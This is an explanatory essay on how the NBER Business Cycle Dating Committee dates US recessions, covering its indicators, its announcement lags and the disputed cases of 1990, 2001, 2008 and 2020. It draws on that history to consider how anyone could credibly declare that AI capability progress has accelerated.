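# The NBER recession committee as a model for declaring that AI progress has accelerated

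## How the committee dates a recession

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is a private, non-profit research organisation founded in 1920. Its Business Cycle Dating Committee decides the months in which each US recession began and ended. The members are academic economists. They have no legal mandate and usually announce a date many months after the event, yet researchers, newspapers and government departments routinely use their dates. The Congressional Research Service briefing *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* describes the committee as the generally recognised arbiter of when recessions begin and end.

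People who study artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to face a similar problem. They have several imperfect measures of what AI systems can do, and they want to know whether progress has sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an independent assessment of how far research had accelerated at the AI company Anthropic in October 2026. In both fields, it is hard to tell from noisy data whether a regime has changed, meaning that a quantity has made a lasting shift in how it behaves. This raises the questions of who has the standing to declare such a change and whether a late but trusted declaration is still useful. The committee has more than four decades of experience with both.

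AI acceleration is a sustained rise, above the earlier trend, in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, include everything from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole process. They think automation could cause acceleration through a feedback loop, in which AI systems write improvements that lead to more capable systems, although a shortage of computing power could dampen it. A capability index combines many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 of them. A time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time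 Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports it for success rates of 50% and 80%, mostly on software tasks.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, presents detecting rapid accelerations as one use of its method, but these measures are noisy and can disagree. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for a change of trend in four measures and found strong evidence of one in three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. It found none in the fourth, an index of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2. The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break at April 2024 in the ECI and October 2024 in the time horizon. Another Epoch AI analysis ties the faster trend to the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Individual readings also have wide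 margins. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper bound for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate, even after METR had enlarged its set of tasks and narrowed the range.

### What counts as a recession

The committee keeps a chronology of peaks and troughs. A peak is the month in which economic activity stops rising, a trough is the month in which it stops falling, and a recession runs from peak to trough. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* assigns the peak month to the expansion and the trough month to the recession. The most recent peak was in February 2020 and the most recent trough in April 2020, so the recession between them lasted two months, March and April.

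The NBER defines a recession as a "significant decline in economic activity" that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee calls these three criteria depth, diffusion and duration. A decline has to meet each of them to some degree, but an extreme reading on one can partly offset a weak reading on another. In 2020, for example, the decline was so deep and widespread that the committee declared a recession without knowing whether it would last.

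The definition depends on whether activity is rising or falling, not on its level. An expansion begins when activity starts to rise from its low, when many people may still be far worse off than before the recession. The NBER's FAQ, *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, gives the example of the June 2009 trough, after which payroll employment took almost five years, until May 2014, to exceed its previous peak.

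Newspapers often use a simpler test, two consecutive quarters of falling real gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's total output, adjusted for inflation). Most of the committee's recessions meet this test, but the 2001 recession does not. The committee rejects the rule partly because it considers other indicators besides GDP. It also considers how deep a decline is, whereas two very slight quarterly declines would satisfy the rule. Its main chronology is monthly, while GDP figures are quarterly. When it does look at quarterly output, it gives equal weight to gross domestic income (GDI), which measures the same activity by adding up incomes instead of spending.

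The committee's definition is much less exact than the rule it rejects. Romer and Romer (2019), both committee members at the time, call it quite vague in *NBER Business Cycle Dating*. It doesn't specify what makes a decline "significant", how far the decline has to spread, how many months are more than a few, or how much weight each measure carries. The Romers would like the procedure to be more quantitative, but they would still leave room for judgement, because extreme weather or a terrorist attack can move the figures in ways that have little to do with the business cycle.

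The Romers also doubt that a recession should be identified by an absolute fall in activity. That test works in the modern United States because normal growth there is moderately positive, so a fall is unusual. In Japan after 2012, normal growth was so low that ordinary fluctuations repeatedly made growth negative. A search for falling output would find four candidate recessions in that period, yet unemployment fell steadily throughout. They would define a recession by a large and rapid rise in slack, the shortfall of activity from its normal level. The NBER economist Solomon Fabricant had explored similar ideas in 1972, including a definition based on a sustained period of growth below its long-term trend.

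An AI acceleration is closer to Fabricant's version of a recession than to the committee's. The best score any model has reached never falls, so there is no equivalent of the line between growth and decline. Anyone declaring an acceleration has to estimate the earlier trend, then decide how large a departure from it counts.

### Six indicators and no formula

For the monthly chronology, the committee mainly consults six series, all of them measures of activity across the whole economy or a large part of it:

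- real personal income less transfers, which is income after inflation, without government payments such as pensions and unemployment benefits
- nonfarm payroll employment, a count of jobs from a survey of employers
- employment as measured by a survey of households
- real personal consumption expenditures, or household spending after inflation
- manufacturing and trade sales, adjusted for price changes
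- industrial production

In recent decades the committee has given the most weight to payroll employment and real personal income less transfers, but it has no fixed rule for which measures to consult or how to weight them. According to the Romers, members find the absolute high and low of each series and compare its behaviour with the average of earlier modern cycles. When the series conflict, members use their judgement. For example, they placed the 2009 trough eight months before the low in payroll employment because other indicators had already begun to recover. They can also draw on evidence they usually discount, such as new claims for unemployment insurance, which in March 2020 showed a collapse that began just after the period covered by the monthly employment surveys.

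The list does not include the unemployment rate, the best-known labour market statistic. Economic activity trends upward and the unemployment rate does not, so the two can turn at different times. Unemployment sometimes rises when the economy is growing more slowly than usual, and it often keeps rising after the trough. After the March 1991 trough, it rose for another 15 months. Earlier NBER researchers used the unemployment rate, and the Romers' proposal to focus on slack would bring it back.

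The list of indicators has changed much more over the decades than the basic idea of a recession. In 1936 the NBER's researchers named forty series they had used to date the Great Depression, including pig iron production, freight car loadings and business failures. Until the 1970s they gave some weight to figures in current dollars, which inflation can push up while the volume of goods falls. The present committee uses only inflation-adjusted or physical measures. AI researchers have to replace their indicators much faster, because a benchmark stops being informative once models reach the top of it. Epoch AI built the ECI to compare models over periods longer than the useful life of any single test. Chan and colleagues take a view close to the committee's on measuring the automation of AI research. They conclude that no single metric is good enough, but that several together can make up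 for each other's weaknesses.

The committee also makes a separate decision about the calendar quarter of each peak and trough. It gives a lot of weight to GDP and GDI, which have no official monthly figures. The two should be equal in principle, but in practice they differ by an amount called the statistical discrepancy, which was particularly important in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009. The committee also considers quarterly averages of its monthly series, especially employment. The quarter it chooses usually contains the month it chooses, with some exceptions. For example, it placed the most recent monthly peak in February 2020 and the most recent quarterly peak in the fourth quarter of 2019.

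### How a private committee became the arbiter

The NBER began dating recessions half a century before it formed the committee. Wesley Clair Mitchell, a founder of the NBER and its first research director, wanted to study how prices, inventories and other series behaved over the business cycle, so he needed to know when each cycle had turned. The NBER published a first set of dates in its *News-Bulletin* in March 1929, based on narrative accounts of business conditions and a few statistical indexes. Nobody regarded them as final. Mitchell and his colleague Arthur Burns admitted in 1946 that most of the dates "were originally fixed in something of a hurry".

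The US government indirectly recognized the NBER's dates in October 1961, when the Department of Commerce launched a monthly publication, *Business Cycle Developments*, that printed the NBER's peaks and troughs. The NBER says the department included them without endorsing them, while the Romers read the publication as treating the dates as "essentially official". The department wrote that, as a general practice, nobody would designate a turning point until at least six months after it occurred. Successor publications kept printing the dates, and the US government has never compiled its own chronology.

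Martin Feldstein, then president of the NBER, set up the committee in its present form in 1978. Before then, the bureau made no formal announcements and published new dates in its books and articles, sometimes with little explanation. Since 1978 the committee has issued a statement for every turning point it has identified. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* lists twelve such determinations, the last in July 2021, and seven memos issued between them.

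The NBER's president appoints the members after consulting the chair of the committee and the chair of the NBER's board. (The NBER's *Kristin Forbes Joins Business Cycle Dating Committee* describes their role as approval, which is a little stronger.) The president needs the approval of the board's executive committee to appoint a new chair. No government body takes part. The economists who made the June 2020 decision, as Conversable Economist (2020) lists them, included Robert Hall of Stanford as chair, Robert Gordon of Northwestern, Valerie Ramey of the University of California, San Diego, Christina and David Romer, and James Poterba of MIT, who as the NBER's president also had the power to appoint members.

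Hall chaired the committee for its first 46 years. Ramey, a member since 2017 according to the NBER, succeeded him in 2024, and Hall has since resigned from the committee. Forbes, who joined recently, has served on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee and the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Members do not work in government when they vote on a date, but several have done so in the past.

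The NBER had published recession dates for 32 years before the government began to print them, and for almost 50 before it had a committee to set them. A new panel on AI progress would need people to trust its first announcement without such a record.

### Why the committee waits, and for how long

The committee describes its approach as retrospective. It waits partly because the data take time to collect and the statistical agencies then revise them. The 1937–1938 recession shows the risk of relying on data that may be revised. Burns and Mitchell first placed its trough in May 1938, because three of the broadest series available to them reached their lows that month. The compilers later revised all three, which moved the low in income to June, the low in consumption to July, and the low in production to a span across May and June. The NBER eventually changed its date to June.

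The rest of the delay arises because the committee, when it names a peak, is asserting that a recession has taken place. If activity began to rise again the day after the announcement, the committee would have to call the upturn a new expansion, not a continuation of the old one. It therefore waits until the decline has gone far enough to count as a recession whatever the economy does next. Before naming a trough, it likewise has to be confident that any new fall would be a separate recession. Jeffrey Frankel, a Harvard economist, explains in *What's in a Recession* that the priority is to be definitive rather than fastest. He adds that plenty of other observers already try to judge the odds of a recession in real time.

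The table gives the announcement lag for every turning point the committee has announced, which is the time between the turning point and the announcement. The dates and lags are the NBER's own, and the recession lengths come from its chronology.

| Recession (peak to trough) | Length in months | Peak announced | Lag in months | Trough announced | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 to July 1980 | 6 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | 8 July 1981 | 12 |
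| July 1981 to November 1982 | 16 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | 8 July 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 to March 1991 | 8 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | 22 December 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 to November 2001 | 8 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | 17 July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 to June 2009 | 18 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | 20 September 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 to April 2020 | 2 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | 19 July 2021 | 15 |
| Average | 9.7 | | 7.3 | | 15.2 |

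The committee has taken 4 to 12 months to announce peaks and 8 to 21 months to announce troughs. The average recession in the table lasted less than ten months, so a lag of seven months covers most of it. The committee announced the peaks of 1990 and 2020 after the recession was over, and the peak of 2001 in the month of the trough. In half of the six cases, the announcement came too late to help anyone soften the recession. On 8 July 1981 the committee announced that the 1980 recession had ended a year earlier, but that same month turned out to be the peak from which the next recession began.

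The committee was also quicker in its early years. It took ten months on average to announce its first two troughs and almost eighteen to announce the four since then. The committee does not explain why troughs take longer to announce than peaks. A likely reason is that recoveries often start slowly and from a low level, so months can pass before a renewed fall would clearly be a new recession. AI researchers have not been faster so far. Epoch AI's estimate that the ECI sped up in April 2024 uses data that run to at least November 2025, nineteen months later.

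In return for the delay, the public gets stable dates. The committee has not changed one since 1978. Before then, the NBER made some revisions, nearly all of them small. A 1975 review moved three peaks by one month each and the 1954 trough by three months.

The record since 1978 is less impressive than it looks, because the NBER has hardly looked for errors. It says it would change a date if it concluded that the date was wrong, but by the Romers' account in 2019, it had not seriously considered any revisions for more than 40 years. They think it should, just as statistical agencies revise their estimates of GDP when better information arrives. Their statistical check found the same recessions as the committee had, but it raised doubts about the starting quarter of four of them, including the one that the committee dates from December 2007. Those dates may be off by a quarter or two. The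 evidence therefore supports the committee more strongly on whether a recession happened than on exactly when it began.

### The case for a single arbiter

The Romers see considerable value in having one quasi-official body choose the dates. It prevents confusion about which months a recession covers, stops people from picking dates that suit their own agendas, and leaves the decision to scholars who know the subject and can weigh the evidence carefully. The NBER fills this role because of its long history in the field and its reputation for expertise and nonpartisanship. People object to particular decisions, but the Romers know of no rival set of modern US dates that attracts significant attention. As committee members, they have an interest in this conclusion, though the absence of a rival is easy to check.

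The point about agendas matters most for AI. A politician may want a recession to have started under someone else, but the employment figures are public, so anyone can check them. In contrast, a few companies hold the best evidence about AI research automation. Chan and colleagues expect that some of it will be too commercially sensitive to publish, and suggest sharing it only with selected auditors or government officials. An arbiter that relied on such evidence would have to persuade people who could not check its work.

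An arbiter also needs a real event to date. The Romers argue that recessions are real events, and that the economy grows for long periods and then deteriorates rapidly in short, distinct bursts. They point out that a statistical model given only GDP, without the NBER's dates, picks out nearly the same episodes. If the economy only sped up and slowed down gradually, a committee could still choose months, but the choice would be arbitrary.

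The Romers also say that the dates are valuable only if they are consistent over time, rest on clear criteria and are supported by the evidence. They think the dates before 1929 are inconsistent with the modern ones, because the early dates came largely from narrative accounts and from indexes that measured deviations from a trend. They want the NBER either to redo the early dates or to present them separately. The NBER still publishes all the dates in one table, which begins with the trough of December 1854.

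## 1990 and 2001: choosing a date when the indicators disagree

The committee has no formula, so its dates depend on how members weigh indicators that turn in different months. The indicators conflicted in the recessions of 1990–1991 and 2001, and the committee explained its choices at some length. After the 2001 recession, White House economists adopted a different starting date without waiting for the committee.

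### July 1990 as a compromise

In a conference call on 21 December 1990, the committee noted that output and employment were falling. The NBER said that day that the peak had probably come between June and September, but it gave no date because many of the figures were preliminary. Four months later the committee chose July. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement April 25, 1991* lists the month in which each main series peaked: June for payroll employment, July for real personal income, August for real manufacturing and trade sales, and September for industrial production. All four had been fairly flat over the summer.

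In *The business cycle dating process*, Hall attributed the spread in turning points to a broad slowdown that began in the spring, followed by a jump in oil prices in August and sharp contractions in car making and some other industries. As a result, employment turned unusually early and industrial production unusually late. Hall called July "a reasonable compromise" and argued from breadth that two more months of strong goods production should not decide the date, since income and employment cover every sector. The committee also had to remove temporary census workers from the employment figures before using them.

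The midpoint of the four peaks falls between July and August, so the preference for broad measures made little difference to the date. When activity is flat at the end of an expansion, the NBER normally places the peak at the end of the flat period, which could have led to a later month. The committee described the summer of 1990 as flat but did not mention this practice when it chose July. Romer and Romer, however, found in 2019 that several measures of employment, hours and slack supported starting the recession a quarter earlier.

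The trough was harder to date. In October 1991 all four series were still well below their July 1990 levels, and employment was barely above its April low. Hall thought any date would be premature, because a new contraction could move the trough to late 1991 or 1992. On 22 December 1992, seven weeks after the presidential election, the NBER announced that the committee had chosen March 1991. According to *So When Exactly Did the Recession Begin?* (Mandel 2004), the George H. W. Bush administration had hoped for that news during the campaign.

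### March 2001, before GDP had fallen for two quarters

The evidence in November 2001 was more mixed. Industrial production had peaked in the autumn of 2000 and fallen by close to 6%, compared with an average of 4.6% in the previous six recessions. Employment had risen until March 2001 and since fallen by about 0.7%, roughly two-thirds of the average decline. Real personal income had not peaked. On the figures then available, GDP had grown slightly in the second quarter and fallen only in the third, so there was no recession under the two-quarter rule.

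In its announcement of 26 November 2001, the NBER committee said it had been unsure whether the decline was large enough to count as a recession until it saw the October data, which included the first employment figures to reflect the September 11 attacks. It acknowledged that without the attacks the decline might have been too mild to qualify. The committee looked for the month of the peak only after it had decided that the decline was a recession.

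Members considered earlier dates because manufacturing had been shrinking for so long. But for five months the rest of the economy had grown faster than manufacturing shrank, and total employment had kept rising. The members decided that the date should follow the overall economy, which meant March. *From Recession to Recovery* (Feldstein and Feldstein, 2001) gives the same reason, explaining that the committee treated employment as the broadest measure and chose the month in which it peaked. Frankel, a committee member, told Fox News that the choice was unanimous.

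The committee still had to explain why income was rising. It argued that real income measures what households can buy, which is not quite the same as economic activity. Fast productivity growth and falling import prices, especially for oil, had raised purchasing power while employment fell. The argument is reasonable, but it meant that the committee set aside one of the two monthly series it considered most important. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures but not on WeirdML, which requires a similar judgement about whether the exception matters.

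### Ending a recession while employment was still falling

By the spring of 2003, output and income had been growing for more than a year, but employment had not. In its April 2003 memo, the NBER committee said it needed more time because of this split. It also said it would treat a new downturn as part of one long recession if activity had never regained its March 2001 level. Output had passed that level in late 2001, but employment was still almost 1.5% below it in January 2003, so members would have had to choose between the two measures.

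On 17 July 2003, the NBER committee announced that it had placed the trough of the recession in November 2001. By the time of the announcement, GDP had risen 4.0% from its low and was 3.3% above its earlier peak. Income and sales had also passed their earlier peaks, but industrial production had not, and employment had not begun to recover. Payrolls had shrunk by almost a million jobs since November 2001, and unemployment had risen from 5.6% to 6.4%.

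The committee declared the recession over because it now treated real GDP as the best single measure of activity, and GDP was rising. All GDP growth since the trough had come from higher productivity, so output could rise while employment fell. GDP was so far above its old peak that the committee concluded any later downturn would be a separate recession.

Strong GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2001 ruled out a trough in any later quarter, and rapid income growth in December helped to rule out that month. Sales and a monthly estimate of GDP had reached their lows in September, but income, employment and industrial production were all substantially lower in October and November. The committee attributed part of the September low to the attacks and disregarded that part, as the NBER has done with strikes. Industrial production and sales then fell sharply between October and November, so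 the committee chose November. It had therefore counted the attacks towards the depth of the recession in 2001 but not towards the date of its trough. This is defensible because depth and timing are separate questions, but a formula would have needed a rule for each.

The 20-month wait gave the committee better data and let GDP rise further above its old peak. In August 2002, the Herald-Standard reported that some economists expected the trough to fall in January or February of that year. The government had only just revised its GDP figures to show three quarters of decline in 2001 instead of one. By waiting, the committee could use the revised figures, compare the case with earlier recessions and make sure that a relapse would not force it to reopen the decision. The conflict over employment was still unresolved when the committee made its announcement. On the figures available in April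 2003, GDP had passed its old peak by the fourth quarter of 2001, so the committee could have made much the same argument sooner, with GDP above that peak by a smaller margin.

The end date of the 2001 recession also depended on how a recession was defined. In the FAQ to its October 2003 memo, the NBER called it defensible to define a recession by either the quantity or the share of resources in use. It said that under either definition, the recession might have lasted much longer than eight months and perhaps had not yet ended. It kept its own definition so that the date would be consistent with earlier ones.

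### The dispute over moving the peak into 2000

The starting date came into question soon afterwards. In January 2004 an NBER spokeswoman said the committee might move the peak from March 2001 to February 2001, or to as early as November 2000 (Gongloff, 2004, *Did recession begin in 2000?*). Revised figures showed that GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.5% in the third quarter of 2000. The committee had also begun to use monthly GDP estimates from the consulting firm Macroeconomic Advisers. Lakshman Achuthan of the Economic Cycle Research Institute, a private research firm, called this a "complete break" with past practice and worried that it would give jobs less weight. Martin Feldstein, still the NBER's president, thought the revisions had made the March date "much too late", according to the news story *Economists Say Recession Started in 2000*.

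George W. Bush stood to gain from an earlier date. He had taken office in January 2001, was running for re-election and often said he had inherited the recession. Crutsinger (2004), in *Recession panel says it is re-examining starting date*, noted that Bill Clinton would then no longer be the first president since Lyndon Johnson without a downturn. The NBER denied any political motive. Frankel, who had served on Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, said nobody had "even hinted at politics".

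Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, then chaired by Gregory Mankiw, did not wait for the committee. *Lessons from the Recent Business Cycle* (2004), its chapter in the Economic Report of the President, explained how revisions had changed the evidence.

| Series | Peak in the data of November 2001 | Peak in the data of early 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Real personal income less transfers | None yet | October 2000 |
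| Payroll employment | March 2001 | February 2001 |
| Industrial production | September 2000 | June 2000 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | August 2000 | June 2000 |
| Monthly GDP estimate | Not used | February 2001 |

The council took the median of the five revised peaks, October 2000, and used the fourth quarter of 2000 as the start of the recession throughout the chapter. Hall told Mandel that the federal government was intervening in the process "for the first time". Mandel called the change election-year manipulation, but he also reported that the Reagan administration had tried in the early 1980s to persuade the NBER to merge the recessions of 1980 and 1981–1982 into a single "Carter Recession". In a 2006 blog post, Mankiw defended the decision as the view of the council's nonpartisan staff and cited a statistical estimate by Marcelle Chauvet and James Hamilton that put the start of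 the recession in September 2000.

The council's case had merit, and anyone could repeat its calculation. But a median gives industrial production and sales, which mainly cover goods, the same weight as employment. The weighting mattered almost immediately because, as Mandel reported, the latest payroll revision moved the employment peak from February back to March 2001. The council's median would still have been October 2000, but the revision restored the original March date for a committee that put employment first. In July 2004 the government revised GDP again and found growth in the second quarter of 2001. Early the next year the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the figures, wrote that the quarter in which GDP peaked "has not been clearly identified".

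The committee kept the peak at March 2001, most likely because of the later revisions, and appears never to have published a formal decision about it. But the NBER's president had publicly disowned the date, so the committee would have helped its case by explaining why it kept it.

The official date did not settle the matter for the public either. *Backdating the Recession* (Foser 2004), written for the liberal group Media Matters for America, reported a poll in which 62% of Americans said it was definitely or probably true that the recession had begun under Clinton. The question began with "Statistics show", which may have encouraged people to agree.

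### Whether a formula could have done better

The committee's treatment of GDP is the strongest evidence that outsiders cannot reproduce its reasoning. In November 2001 and April 2003, the committee gave GDP relatively little weight and called employment probably the most reliable indicator. In July 2003, it called GDP the best single measure and used it to override employment. It cited precedents for this, including a 1967 list of nine series used in dating, six of which measured output, income or trade. But a reader of the April memo could not have known which measure would prevail in July. In the same memo, the committee said that, to its knowledge, the NBER had never changed a date, overlooking the revisions of 1975.

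The committee's defenders can reply that fixed weights would have done worse. In its 2001 announcement, the committee published how many months before (−) or after (+) the committee's chosen date each series had peaked. The last column of the table is the unweighted average of the available figures in each row.

| Peak | Employment | Real income | Industrial production | Real sales | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
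| 1960 | 0 | +1 | −3 | −3 | −1.3 |
| 1969 | +3 | +8 | −2 | −2 | +1.8 |
| 1973 | +11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.8 |
| 1980 | +2 | −1 | −7 | −10 | −4.0 |
| 1981 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −6 | −1.3 |
| 1990 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 2001 | 0 | No peak | −6 | −7 | −4.3 |

The average comes within three months of the committee's date in five of the seven cases, but is about four months early in 1980 and 2001. Employment alone matches March 2001 exactly, but is 11 months late in 1973. Dating by employment alone would also have extended the 2001 recession to July 2003, when payrolls reached their low in the figures the council used. These comparisons treat the committee's dates as correct, which is part of what its critics dispute.

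The history of the two-quarter rule is better evidence, because it does not depend on the committee's dates. Under the rule, there was no recession according to the data available in November 2001, a recession after the July 2002 revision, and no recession again after the July 2004 revision. The Associated Press reported that the 2004 figures showed GDP falling in the first quarter of 2001, rising in the second and falling in the third. The committee's answer stayed the same throughout. However, its claim that its indicators were less subject to revision looks weaker, since all four had changed by early 2004.

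More elaborate formulas do better. Leamer (2008), in *What's a Recession, Anyway?*, built an algorithm from payroll employment, civilian employment, industrial production and the unemployment rate. It reproduces the committee's dates almost perfectly, except for the 1973 peak, which it places in September 1974. So the dates are not arbitrary, and some fixed rule might have worked. But Leamer already knew the dates the algorithm had to match. On data through June 2008, it did not yet detect the recession that the committee later dated from December 2007.

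It is therefore fairer to call the committee opaque about how it chooses the month than about how it decides whether there was a recession. Romer and Romer suggest that the NBER could state how large and fast a movement in GDP, employment or unemployment would normally have to be to count as a recession. Members could still depart from this guideline, but they would have to explain why.

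## 2008 and 2020: a call that took a year and one that took four months

The committee took twelve months to announce the peak of December 2007, its longest lag for a peak, and four months to announce the peak of February 2020, its shortest. Four economists took part in both decisions and used much the same indicators each time, so most of the difference in lag probably comes from the recessions.

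### The evidence during 2008

In the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008*, a memo on its methods, the committee again called real GDP the best single measure of economic activity. The recession had just begun, but GDP appeared to be growing for most of 2008.

Employment turned down first, and only slightly. On 1 February, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2008) reported that payrolls had fallen by 17,000 in January, and described them as essentially unchanged. The same release raised the December gain from 18,000 to 82,000, but its annual revision lowered the total number of jobs in December by 376,000, 22 times the January fall. CNNMoney's *Job shock* (2008) pointed out that the first estimate for August 2007 had also shown a fall, which was later revised to a gain. A month later, the bureau's *Payrolls in February 2008* reported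 a loss of 63,000 jobs and cut the December gain to 41,000.

Meanwhile, the news on output improved. In May Edward Lazear, chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the data were "pretty clear that we are not in a recession" (quoted on the economics blog Econbrowser, December 2008). On 28 August the BEA raised its estimate of second-quarter growth from an annual rate of 1.9% to 3.3% (*Gross Domestic Product and Corporate Profits*, 2008). Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez called this rate encouraging (Department of Commerce, 2008).

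Some of that growth came from the government's early response to the slowdown, which therefore made the recession harder to see. IndustryWeek's *Exports Push U.S. GDP to 3.3% Growth* (2008) credited exports above all, but noted that the stimulus had helped. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2009), tax rebates added $311.6 billion at an annual rate to households' disposable income in the second quarter, or about $78 billion in the quarter itself.

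Job losses stayed moderate until the autumn of 2008. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found in *Employment during the 2007–2009 recession* (2011) that payrolls fell by 1.2% in the first nine months of the recession, in line with the mild recessions of 1990–1991 and 2001. On 3 October 2008, Hederman and Sherk (2008) reported in *Heritage Employment Report* that the economy had lost 159,000 jobs in September. They wrote that the loss raised concerns about the economy "tipping into a recession", although it was already in the tenth month of one. Losses averaged 712,000 a month from October 2008 to March 2009, after the financial crisis had cut off credit.

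### Choosing December 2007

The committee held a conference call on 28 November. Time's *It's a recession! Finally! A real recession!* (2008) reports that the committee's chair, Robert Hall, had said a year earlier that members usually don't hold such a call until they are convinced that a turning point has occurred, and that they then discuss when it happened.

The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* puts the indicators' peaks at different points over about three-quarters of a year: the third quarter of 2007 for gross domestic income, November for household employment, December for payrolls and real personal income less transfers, January 2008 for industrial production, and the second quarter of 2008 for GDP and real sales. Frankel (2008), in *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession*, described output as a rough plateau from the autumn of 2007 to the summer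 of 2008. In January 2008 the committee had called GDP the best single measure, but by December it found GDP ambiguous and relied mainly on payrolls because the employment figures were clearer. In 2003 it had shifted weight in the opposite direction, toward GDP.

Later revisions changed the GDP figures substantially. The first column of the table comes from the Treasury's *U.S. Economic Statistics* (2009), except for the last row, which gives the BEA's first estimate. The second column comes from Frankel's *Revised GDP Statistics from the Commerce Department Illuminate the Recession* (2009), and the third from *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. All figures are annual growth rates in percent.

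| Quarter | Early figures | July 2009 figures | December 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, fourth | −0.2 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| 2008, first | +0.9 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| 2008, second | +2.8 | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| 2008, third | −0.5 | −2.7 | −2.1 |
| 2008, fourth | −3.8 | −5.4 | −8.5 |

The revisions showed a deeper recession but did not make its first month any clearer. The new decline in the first quarter of 2008, which Frankel took as further support for the committee's date, is weaker evidence than it looks. In both sets of revised figures, growth in the second quarter more than made up for that decline, so GDP still peaked in the second quarter. By 2011 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had also moved the payroll peak to January 2008, a month after the date the committee had chosen partly from payroll data.

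Early GDP estimates are least reliable when people most want to know whether a recession has begun. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2011) explains that in a recession some firms close and others answer surveys only partly or not at all. Its first estimate for any quarter also relies on assumptions where it has only two months of data. The bureau first reported that GDP fell at a rate of 3.8% in the fourth quarter of 2008. Four weeks later it revised the figure to 6.2%, and by July 2011 to 8.9%.

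The two-quarter rule would have been even slower, because GDP had not yet fallen for two consecutive quarters when the committee made its announcement. The second fall appeared in the fourth-quarter estimate, published on 30 January 2009. The rule would also have placed the start of the recession in the middle of 2008. Frankel observed that people who thought the committee was slow and people who wanted it to follow the rule were asking for opposite things.

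### What policymakers did before the announcement

The Federal Reserve, Congress and the Treasury did not wait for the committee. The table lists their main decisions alongside figures released shortly before each one.

| Date | Event | Recent official figures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 30 January 2008 | The Federal Reserve cuts its main interest rate from 4.25% to 3% | Payrolls up 18,000 in December |
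| 13 February 2008 | President Bush signs the Economic Stimulus Act, which includes the tax rebates | Payrolls down 17,000 in January |
| 18 March 2008 | The Federal Reserve cuts the rate to 2.25% | Payrolls down 63,000 in February |
| 7 September 2008 | The government takes control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, with Treasury support | GDP up 3.3% in the second quarter |
| 3 October 2008 | Congress authorises the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion on rescuing the financial system | Payrolls down 159,000 in September |
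| 29 October 2008 | The Federal Reserve cuts the rate to 1% | No newer monthly payroll figure |
| 1 December 2008 | The committee announces the peak | Payrolls down 1.2 million so far in 2008 |
| 17 February 2009 | President Obama signs a stimulus package of almost $800 billion | GDP down 3.8% in the fourth quarter |

Before the announcement, the Federal Reserve's policymakers had also forecast that the economy would shrink until the middle of 2009, according to a Bloomberg story reposted on Bonddad Blog (2008). That December, the Congressional Research Service wrote that policymakers hoping to soften a recession "cannot wait" for an official declaration, because the recession may be over by then. It added that there is often little doubt about a recession well before the committee announces it. In 2008 that was true only in the last few months. At the end of August, the Commerce Secretary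 was still praising the economy's resilience.

An earlier announcement might have ended some officials' optimism sooner and brought a larger response. The biggest fiscal package came eleven weeks after the committee announced the peak, but in those weeks a new president and Congress took office and the economic figures became much worse. Frankel (2010) thought that party politics and the size of the national debt kept the package below $800 billion, and an earlier announcement would not have changed either of them.

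The lag seems to have done little harm. To influence policy before the September crisis, the committee would have had to declare a recession when job losses were mild and GDP was apparently growing at 3.3%. Better data would have helped more than a bolder committee. Caution probably added a month or two at the end of the delay, when Congress and the Federal Reserve were already taking emergency measures.

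The delay did little harm because other institutions had their own forecasts and the authority to act on them. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates in January 2008 because it feared a recession, without first establishing that one had begun. A late declaration about AI would do as little harm only if some other body had the evidence and the power to act first.

### Waiting to declare the recession over

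In early May 2009 Robert Gordon, a member of the committee, published a study which found that the recession was almost over. He noted that new claims for unemployment insurance had peaked, as they had shortly before each of the previous five recessions ended. Advisor Perspectives' *When the Referee Says "Game Over" Too Soon* (2009) criticised him for it that July. The committee announced 16 months after Gordon's study that the trough had come in June 2009, so he had been nearly right.

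The committee met in person on 8 April 2010 to consider the trough. Most indicators had turned up, and employers had added 162,000 jobs in March, the most in three years, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *'Premature' to say recession has ended, economists' committee says*. But in the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement April 12, 2010*, the committee said that naming a date would be premature, because many of the figures were preliminary and it did not rely on forecasts. It also reviewed and reaffirmed the December 2007 peak.

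Gordon published a dissent. Frankel also believed the recession was probably over, but he was comfortable with the decision to wait. He put the chance of a new steep fall at more than 1%. Such a fall might force the committee to retract the trough, and he thought a habit of changing dates would undermine the committee's purpose.

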